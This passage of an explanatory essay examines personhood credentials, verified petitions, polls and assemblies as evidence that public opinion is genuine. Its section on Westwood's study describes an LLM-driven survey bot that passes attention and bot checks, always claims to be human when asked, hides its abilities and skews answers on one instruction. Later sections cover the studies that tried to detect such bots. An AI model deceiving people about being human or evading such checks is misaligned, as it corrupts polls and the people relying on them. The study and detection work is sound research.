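By World's own count, it had verified about 18 million people by 2026, up from 6 million in July 2024. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human. World paid people in cryptocurrency tokens for being scanned. Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data collected there because the tokens had induced people to consent. The Philippine privacy regulator also ruled that token payments made consent invalid, and Hong Kong's called the collection of face and iris images excessive. A petition that relied on World ID could therefore lose its means of verification if a regulator stepped in.

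Vouching needs no documents or scans. A residents' association could start with members who know one another in person and let them vouch for their neighbours. A voucher is good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that they have joined only once. A man who plays football in one village and sings in a choir in another could get a credential from each group without either noticing.

### What a credential would have shown about the depot emails

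In the audit imagined at the start, the council's 5,000 emails included 300 from invented senders, 200 under stolen names and 500 repeats. If the council had required a credential with each message, the 300 would have been excluded because invented people can't enrol, and the credentials' pseudonyms would have stopped the 500 repeats.

Credentials offer less protection against stolen names, because a credential contains no name. A firm could not sign for 200 residents without their secret keys. But one employee with a genuine credential could use it once and type a neighbour's name into the form, and the proof would still be valid. A council that wants names has to check them separately. If it does, about 4,000 messages are left, the correct number of objectors. The phone can also sign the text of the message, which prevents anyone from changing the wording afterwards.

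The credential doesn't help with the other questions about fake opinion. Residents who used a chatbot, wrote after a call from the rival firm or took money to write would all pass. The credential also would not show whether foreign accounts had urged people to object. It could limit those accounts only if the social network required credentials too.

The council also wants to know where the senders live, but the credential doesn't show whether its holder lives in the town or in Lisbon. Adler and colleagues suggest combining it with another credential that certifies something else about the person, such as their address. Using an issuer that serves only local residents would have the same effect. But every added fact makes it easier to work out who signed. If 30% of the town's 40,000 adults have credentials, Maya is one of 12,000 possible signers. If the petition asks for proof that she lives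 on the street next to the site, which has 60 adults, she is one of about 18.

### How verified signatures can discredit the rest

Suppose 10,000 real residents sign the depot petition, and 3,000 of them verify their signatures with credentials. An official who wants the depot can then truthfully say that 70% of the signatures are unverified and let listeners conclude that bots produced them. Without credentials, all 10,000 signatures would have had the same status, and the official would have needed some reason to single out 7,000 of them.

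Adler and colleagues warn that others might discount contributions from people who don't verify themselves, or call those contributions disinformation. They compare this effect to the liar's dividend.

The 3,000 verified signatures are still useful, because the official can no longer say that hardly anyone objects. Whether they are enough to stop the plan depends on which signatures the council counts. Under the rule used earlier to illustrate Lohmann's model, the chair subtracts about 1,000 habitual objectors and drops the plan if more than 3,000 people remain. The chair would therefore drop the plan if every signature counted, since 9,000 would remain, but go ahead if only verified signatures counted, since 2,000 would remain.

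An honest official could correct for uptake. If 30% of the town has credentials, the official could estimate from 3,000 verified signatures that there are 3,000 ÷ 0.3 = 10,000 real ones. But this works only if the people who signed are as likely to have credentials as everyone else. Suppose opponents of the depot are poorer or more suspicious of official technology, and 15% of them have credentials, compared with 45% of its supporters. If 10,000 people sign against the depot and 5,000 sign for it, the verified totals are 1,500 against and 2,250 for, so the side with half as many signers appears to be ahead.

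Actual uptake is usually well below 30%. Liang (2026), in *Indonesia's IKD digital ID passes 20.5M users*, reports that 208 million Indonesians have registered for electronic ID, so about one in ten uses the government's digital version. The digital version is a state ID, not a personhood credential, but it shows how low adoption can be even where most people have the underlying document. At that rate, the depot petition would have about 1,000 verified signatures. World's 18 million holders are about 0.2% of the global population, which would give the petition around 20, though holders are spread unevenly and some towns would have many more.

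Some people could not get a credential even if they wanted one. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and note that refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. Others live far from a scanner or would find the technology difficult.

Proponents reasonably reply that as AI accounts become harder to recognise, people may start to distrust all strangers online, which would also hurt some groups more than others. A credential gives people whose word would otherwise be dismissed a way to be believed. Adler and colleagues also suggest that services use credentials only for optional extras, so that people without one keep their basic access. That would let the 7,000 residents sign the petition, but it would also create two classes of signature, and an official could still treat theirs as inferior.

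An official could make this worse by borrowing another argument from the paper. Adler and colleagues reason that AI agents working for trustworthy people will have a strong incentive to prove that they do, so agents that offer no proof will look suspicious. This is sound only if honest parties can easily get the proof. The 7,000 residents had ordinary reasons for not having a credential, so an official who treated its absence as a sign of guilt would be misapplying the argument.

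### Renting, theft and software that acts for its owner

Someone other than the rightful holder can control a genuine credential. Users of Idena, a system that verified people with tests they all took at the same time, rented their keys to people who ran many accounts with them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential. People in these farms would pass the check and then hand the account to a bot.

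Limits make this kind of fraud much more expensive. Broadband for America paid about 50 cents for each of its 8.5 million fake net neutrality comments. If each comment had required a credential, the firms could not have just copied names from a database. They would have needed 8.5 million different people to lend their credentials. Limits would do less to stop a campaign against one town. If people would rent out a credential for $10, a depot company could buy 5,000 signatures for $50,000. As Porcelli notes, people who rent out their credentials give up their own chance to appear on the site, but that doesn't matter to someone who doesn't care about the depot.

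Issuers can reduce credential renting by setting short expiry dates or by checking again that the original holder is present. World's app can compare a selfie with the face image that the Orb took. *BioBind* (2026) describes draft World designs that would tie a fresh face match to a particular credential and a particular site's request. The interval between checks matters too. Torpey reports that in World's product for Zoom calls, one check keeps a "Human" badge on an account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. Even a check at every signature would only ensure that the original holder was present, and that person could still be paid to sign.

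If a thief uses Maya's phone to sign first, the site will reject her signature as a duplicate. That would alert her, and she could recompute her pseudonym, identify the false signature and ask the site to remove it. Cancelling the stolen credential is harder if the issuer protected her privacy by keeping no link between Maya and her key, because it can't tell which key to cancel. If the credential expires soon, she could wait for a new one.

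Owners may also deliberately give their credentials to software. Adler and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a person could prove that an AI assistant works for someone real and could lose the privilege if the assistant misbehaved. World is moving in this direction, and Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that its new tools for banks include AI agent verification.

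A site that receives Porcelli's tokens can't distinguish a person from a program the person has authorised. A resident's program could therefore object to every planning application a council received for a year, with valid proof that one real person was behind each objection, even if that person had read none of the applications. Nor would credentials help a Californian agency decide whether someone's use of AI counts as ordinary participation under SB 1159. The agency could count how often one pseudonym had written to it, but it couldn't tell how much thought went into each message.

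### When the government being criticised issues the credentials

A system based on government ID lets the state help decide whose opposition counts as verified. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government might suppress credible dissent by refusing credentials to its critics.

Porcelli examines what a state could do under the token design. By revoking a dissident's identity data, it could stop them from collecting new tokens. Their existing tokens would work until the issuer next changed its key, and after that they could sign nothing more. If the state obtained the issuer's records, it could see who collected tokens and how often, but not where they spent them, so past signatures would stay secret.

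The technology also can't hide everything else that identifies a person online. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) explains that credentials are made unlinkable to stop services from using them to profile people. But a petition site can still record Maya's IP address, and police can still ask for it. The protection also helps only residents who trust it. Few people can check a cryptographic proof themselves, and someone who assumes the government is watching may not sign even if it isn't.

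A dishonest issuer could also invent supporters by creating thousands of keys that belong to nobody. It could use them to sign petitions for its own plans, and the proofs would pass every check. Because the system hides which key belongs to whom, outsiders could not inspect the holders one by one. They could compare the number of keys with the population, but that is a weak test when uptake is low. If 12,000 of a town's 40,000 adults have credentials, the issuer could add 28,000 false ones before the total exceeded the number of adults. Because outsiders could not easily rule out this kind of fraud, a losing side could dismiss a genuine verified petition by alleging, without evidence, that the issuer was corrupt.

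Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and, above all, several competing issuers, so that no single institution controls access. Someone who distrusted the government could get a credential from a biometric system or a charity instead. But each person could then hold a credential from every issuer and sign more than once. Suppose the depot petition accepts three issuers and receives 3,500 signatures through government ID, 3,000 through World ID and 2,500 through a vouching system. If each issuer ensures that no one signs twice with its credentials, the 9,000 signatures could come from anywhere between 3,500 and 9,000 people. An official who wants the depot could cite the lower figure to play down the opposition.

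Issuers could prevent these duplicates by checking each applicant against other issuers' records before issuing a credential. Adler and colleagues think this might work if all the issuers relied on the same underlying document, such as a state ID card. A resident who had chosen the charity because she distrusted the government would then need a government card to get the charity's credential.

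## Verified petitions, polls and turnout as evidence that opinion is real

Few petitions accept personhood credentials, but several governments have for years run official petition systems that verify signers with anything from an email address to a bank login. These systems are the closest thing to a test of whether verifying signers makes officials or the public believe them.

### The UK Parliament's petition site

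British citizens and UK residents may sign each petition on the UK Parliament website once. According to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, the government responds to a petition with 10,000 signatures, and MPs almost always debate one that reaches 100,000. Signers give a name, an email address, a country and a postcode, then click a link in a confirmation email. Nobody checks the name against a register. The site's staff block bots and disposable email addresses. UK Parliament says it aims to balance making it easy to register support with discouraging dishonesty.

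In 2016, staff removed 77,000 fraudulent signatures from a petition for a second referendum on EU membership, according to UK Parliament's *An authenticity check on people supporting petition for 2nd EU referendum*. The petition had more than three million signatures by then (SBS's *Thousands of fake names on Brexit poll*), so staff had removed about one in forty. They may have missed others, since someone with five ordinary email accounts could sign five times under different names.

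In November 2024 a small business owner started a petition for a new general election, and it closed with 3,084,713 signatures. When MPs debated it on 6 January 2025, the Labour MP Yasmin Qureshi said it had grown partly because of misinformation and "foreign interference". The Independent's *Calls for general election ballooned after ‘foreign interference’, MP claims* reports that some MPs groaned, and its account of the speech includes no evidence for her claim. Signatures from abroad would not have been evidence of interference, because British citizens who live abroad may sign. The petition would have fallen below the debate threshold only if about 97% of its signatures were invalid.

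Hardly anyone in the debate followed Qureshi's lead. The Conservative Sir Edward Leigh urged the government not to dismiss the petition as "cooked up abroad". Jamie Stone, who chairs the Petitions Committee, said the number of signatories made it reasonable to assume that a great many people felt the same way (Parallel Parliament's *General Election* (2025)). The minister, Ellie Reeves, refused an election because voters had given Labour a mandate six months earlier. Verifying all three million signatures would presumably not have changed her answer. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, said the 8,000 signers in his constituency had known there would be no election, so for them the petition was a way to register anger.

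The British site's weak point is that outsiders can't check its signatures, because it publishes the number in each constituency but no names. Social media users claimed that the data showed thousands of signatures under MPs' names. Full Fact's *General election petition data doesn’t show it’s been signed with MPs’ names* explained that this was false, but doubtful readers had to rely on the fact-checker and the site's staff.

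### Finland and the European Union

Finland has had a citizens' initiative since 2012. If 50,000 citizens of voting age support a proposal within six months, Parliament must consider it. People who sign online prove who they are with the same bank login or mobile identification they use for other official business, so a campaign can't invent signers, and duplicate signatures are easy to catch. The system reduces privacy because it ties each signature to an identified person. Personhood credentials are meant to remove that link.

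The checks did not stop a popular cause from gathering support. About 167,000 people, or 3% of the population, supported the 2013 initiative for same-sex marriage, and Parliament passed it in 2014 by 105 votes to 92. Opponents then collected more than 100,000 signatures through the same system for an initiative to reverse the law, which Parliament rejected in 2017. Because both petitions had passed the same checks, legislators who wanted to reject either one had to argue about marriage rather than whether the signatures were real.

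A European Citizens' Initiative needs a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. Depending on the country, signers give an identity document number or details such as their address and date of birth, or they sign with an electronic ID. National authorities then check the signatures, sometimes by testing a random sample. Stop Destroying Videogames asked the EU to prevent publishers from remotely disabling games people had bought. It collected 1,448,270 signatures, of which the authorities accepted 1,294,188, according to Gaming Amigos' *Stop Killing Games Campaign Surpasses Threshold with 1.2 Million+ Valid Signatures*.

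About 10.6% of the signatures therefore failed verification. Hitmarker's *Stop Killing Games confirms 1.3 million verified signatures* describes the pass rate as one of the highest for any European initiative. A failed signature isn't necessarily forged, since the signer may have mistyped a document number, moved house or signed twice by accident. The European failure rate is four times the British removal rate mostly because the European authorities checked more thoroughly. An official who wanted to belittle the European petition could still truthfully say that it had more than 150,000 invalid signatures.

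It is hard to say how much the identity check reduces participation. The British election petition attracted signatures equal to about 4.5% of the population in six months, and the video game initiative about 0.3% of the EU's in a year, but their subjects, languages and publicity also differed. A 2023 European Commission review drew on several surveys, including an exit survey of people who had signed through the Commission's central website (European Commission), which can't reach people who gave up when the form asked for their identity number. Finland's experience suggests that the barrier is low where nearly everyone already has a suitable login.

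Verifying signatures has not guaranteed action, because the European Commission can delay without disputing them. Stop Destroying Videogames was the fourteenth valid European Citizens' Initiative since the scheme began in 2012. The Commission's *14th valid initiative 'Stop Destroying Videogames' submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the deadline for an official reply, but the rules don't oblige the Commission to propose a law. Campaigners complain in citizens-initiative.eu's *Disappointing report of the Commission on the implementation of the ECI* that the Commission avoids clear commitments on initiatives whose aims it says it shares. The Commission postponed its decision on an initiative against fur farming until March 2026.

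### Switzerland's forged signatures

In Switzerland, 100,000 voters can force a national vote on a change to the constitution. Campaigners collect the signatures on paper, often through firms that pay their collectors, and local officials check each entry against the register of voters. The officials can confirm that the voter exists and is eligible to sign, but not that the voter actually signed, so a collector who knows someone's name, address and date of birth can forge an entry.

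In September 2024 the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger reported that commercial collectors had forged signatures on a large scale. Swissinfo wrote that about a dozen initiatives were under suspicion. By January 2026, when police searched several collecting firms, the authorities had received reports of about 30,000 suspect signatures for some twenty initiatives since October 2022 (Swissinfo). That averages 1,500 per initiative, or 1.5% of the 100,000 required. Some initiatives had far more. Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures* reports that one complaint covered about 21,000 signatures for five initiatives, an average of 4,200 each. Forgeries on that scale would wrongly put an initiative on the ballot only if local officials had accepted them and the initiative had passed 100,000 by a small margin.

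The Swiss government said there was no reliable evidence that any vote had come about only because of forgeries (Swissinfo). It also said it had no legal basis for rechecking the signatures and would not do so. Rutz (2025), in *Signature fraud shocks Switzerland*, argues instead that Swiss voters had decided on proposals that should never have reached them, but neither side can prove its claim without a recheck.

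Swiss authorities have since stopped accepting signatures on forms where a relative filled in the signer's name, as some families used to do, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland cracks down on fake referendum signatures*. This is honest discounting, since the rule is the same for every campaign, but it excludes some people who really did sign. Swissinfo's *Measures against Swiss ‘signatures scam’ appear to have an effect* quotes the Federal Chancellor, Viktor Rossi, as confident that the peak had passed.

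The scandal also strengthened the case for electronic collection, and the government has planned limited trials. If signers had to use a state electronic ID, a collector could no longer forge a signature with a pen and an address list. But signing online takes less effort than stopping at a stall, so Parliament might want a higher signature threshold. Some voters would also distrust the electronic ID, which the Swiss approved by only 50.4% to 49.6% in September 2025.

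### Better counting and greater trust

Identity checks clearly improve counts, but the figures above describe signatures and do not measure whether people trust them. Rutz's claim that the Swiss scandal rocked trust in direct democracy is a journalist's judgement of the mood. If it is right, forgeries equal to a few per cent of the required signatures did more damage to trust in Switzerland than the British site's much weaker checks did in Westminster, where most speakers took the three million signatures seriously.

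One reason may be that people expected more of the Swiss system. Another is that the British petition was not binding, so its opponents had little reason to attack its signatures. A better test would show legislators the same petition with and without identity checks, then ask how many signers they thought were real and how they would vote. Identity checks might well affect the two answers differently, because a legislator can accept that every signer is real and still refuse the request.

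### Polls as a check on who chose to write

A petition counts only people who chose to sign. In a random poll, the pollster chooses whom to ask. If every adult in the depot town has the same chance of selection, and *n* of them answer, the share *p* who oppose the depot will, 95% of the time, be within this distance of the true share:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 people and 60% opposition, the distance is about 3 percentage points.

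The same poll could easily test the chair's claim about bots without tracing any senders. If 5,000 of the town's 40,000 adults emailed the council, about 12.5% of the sample should say that they did, give or take 2 points. If bots sent all but 500 of the emails, the true share is about 1.25%. Neblo's estimates for Americans suggest that self-reports run at about one and a half times the true figure, which would raise 1.25% only to about 2%.

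Polls also have faults. Most people refuse to take part, and pollsters can adjust for age or education but not for differences they haven't measured. Wording also affects results, as the gap between Gallup and Annenberg on local data centres showed.

A poll's exposure to fake respondents depends on how the pollster recruits people. An address-recruited panel admits only people the pollster has invited by writing to homes drawn at random from a list of postal addresses. To get 50 fake people into a random sample of 1,000 from the depot town, an attacker would need to control the replies of about 2,000 adults. Anyone can apply to join an opt-in panel, usually for small payments, so one attacker can apply 50 times. River sampling is even more open because it recruits people through links and pop-ups as they browse.

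### Westwood's synthetic respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood showed how well software can pose as a survey respondent. He built a program that read survey pages, sent the questions to a language model and entered the answers. Each run used an invented person's age, income, state and party, and the program kept track of its earlier answers. It imitated human reading times and mouse movements and typed its answers one key at a time, with typos.

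An AI survey respondent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive people and bots. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such as writing code in an old programming language.

A single extra instruction could then bias the answers. When Westwood told the program to favour the Republicans, the Republican share for the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. The invented people still reported the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked that mix would not have noticed the bias.

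Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. A one-point lead among 1,599 people is about 16 respondents, so 16 fake respondents backing the other candidate would erase it. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) gives a cost of five cents per response, so 52 would cost $2.60.

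Polls on local disputes are often much less close. If 60% of 1,000 residents oppose the depot and 40% support it, an attacker would need 200 fake supporters to produce a tie, and far more in a poll that finds 71% against data centres. A small attack is therefore unlikely to reverse a large majority, although it could still make one look doubtful.

Westwood wrote that surveys recruited by address or random phone calls are probably immune. He also noted that an attacker would need accounts on a panel and an invitation to the poll. Dartmouth's article quotes him without those limits: "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people." An official could cite that sentence to dismiss any unwelcome poll, including the kinds Westwood considered probably immune.

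### The replies, and what later tests found

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood conflated three things: a person who uses AI to help with an answer, a program that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and a program that belongs to a panel without being detected. Westwood had demonstrated only the second. Panel companies also monitor each member's devices, history and behaviour over many surveys, so one convincing survey isn't enough to escape detection. Rothschild and colleagues add that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't test his claims. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

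Prolific also paid for a study that found likely machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. For a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the flagged answers were so poor that the researchers blamed old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake and had not let outsiders examine its detector.

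A study in October 2026 gave both sides some support. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that people nearly always passed and agents often failed, and counted anyone who failed at least one of these as a possible AI.

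| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
| --- | --- |
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The samples were small, between 76 and 205 people per platform, and some who failed may have been humans who pasted text or looked up an answer. Prolific's rate was not statistically different from that of the people tested in person. Verasight, which came second, had answered Westwood in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) by describing how it checks phones, voter records and locations. The risk that AI agents are answering online polls is therefore a reasonable concern about some sources, but a weak reason to ignore others.

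The suspect answers changed a result. When respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been chance.

Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the tests. One designer who knew the tests built an agent that they never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey and took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person. They reason that nobody would run it to earn a $1 fee. This is reassuring about fraud for money but much less so about politics. At $6.23 each, the 52 fake responses that could have reversed a presidential poll would cost about $324, though they would also require 52 accounts that got past the panel's own checks.

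The cost of using AI agents to take surveys may also fall quickly. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) paired freely downloadable models with off-the-shelf browser-control software. Each combination completed a survey on its own, though it left traces that a careful researcher might detect. Low estimates of how many agents take surveys may therefore already be out of date.

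Address-based recruitment keeps invented people out, but it can't stop an invited person from asking a chatbot what to answer. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Respondents have less use for a chatbot when asked simply whether to build the depot than when asked to write a paragraph.

### Crowds and citizens' assemblies

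The 600 people who march against the depot have each given up an afternoon, which in Lohmann's terms makes the march a stronger signal than 600 clicks. A crowd is good evidence that some people care a great deal, but it leaves out those who work weekends, look after children, can't walk far or fear the police. It also doesn't show how many people who stayed home agree with the marchers.

Critics can accuse marchers of being paid without blaming any technology, and real cases make the accusation believable. In New Orleans in 2017 and 2018, a contractor for the utility Entergy hired actors to pose as supporters of a new gas power plant at public meetings. Most got about $60, and those who spoke got about $200. The city council later fined Entergy $5 million but let the plant go ahead. At $60 each, faking the 600-person depot march would cost $36,000 and depend on 600 people keeping quiet, which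 is one reason to ask for evidence before believing that a large crowd was paid. A reporter can also ask the marchers where they live.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually between 50 and 200, chosen partly at random to match the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, then vote on recommendations. Their considered opinion may differ from what they would have told a pollster beforehand. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. Thirteen months later, 66.4% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban.

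Even so, most people invited to an assembly decline, and those who accept probably have more free time and more interest in politics. Many assemblies pay members an allowance so that poorer people can attend, which lets a critic truthfully call them paid. Critics can also attack how members are selected. In 2018 the Irish organisers discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts. The seven had joined after the abortion vote, but a critic could easily leave that out.

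| Signal | What it shows | Denial that remains available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petition with an email check (UK) | Many people probably support the request | Bots, repeat signers or foreigners inflated the total |
| Paper signatures checked against a register (Switzerland) | The named voters exist | Collectors forged the signatures |
| Petition with an identity check (Finland, EU) | A known number of eligible people signed | They are a vocal minority, or a campaign misled them |
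| Poll recruited by address | Roughly what share of the public holds a view | The question was slanted, or unusual people answered |
| Opt-in online poll | What panel members think, if the company screens them well | AI agents answered it |
| Crowd in the street | Some people care enough to come | Someone paid them or bused them in |
| Citizens' assembly | What a cross-section thinks after hearing evidence | The organisers picked the members or the experts |
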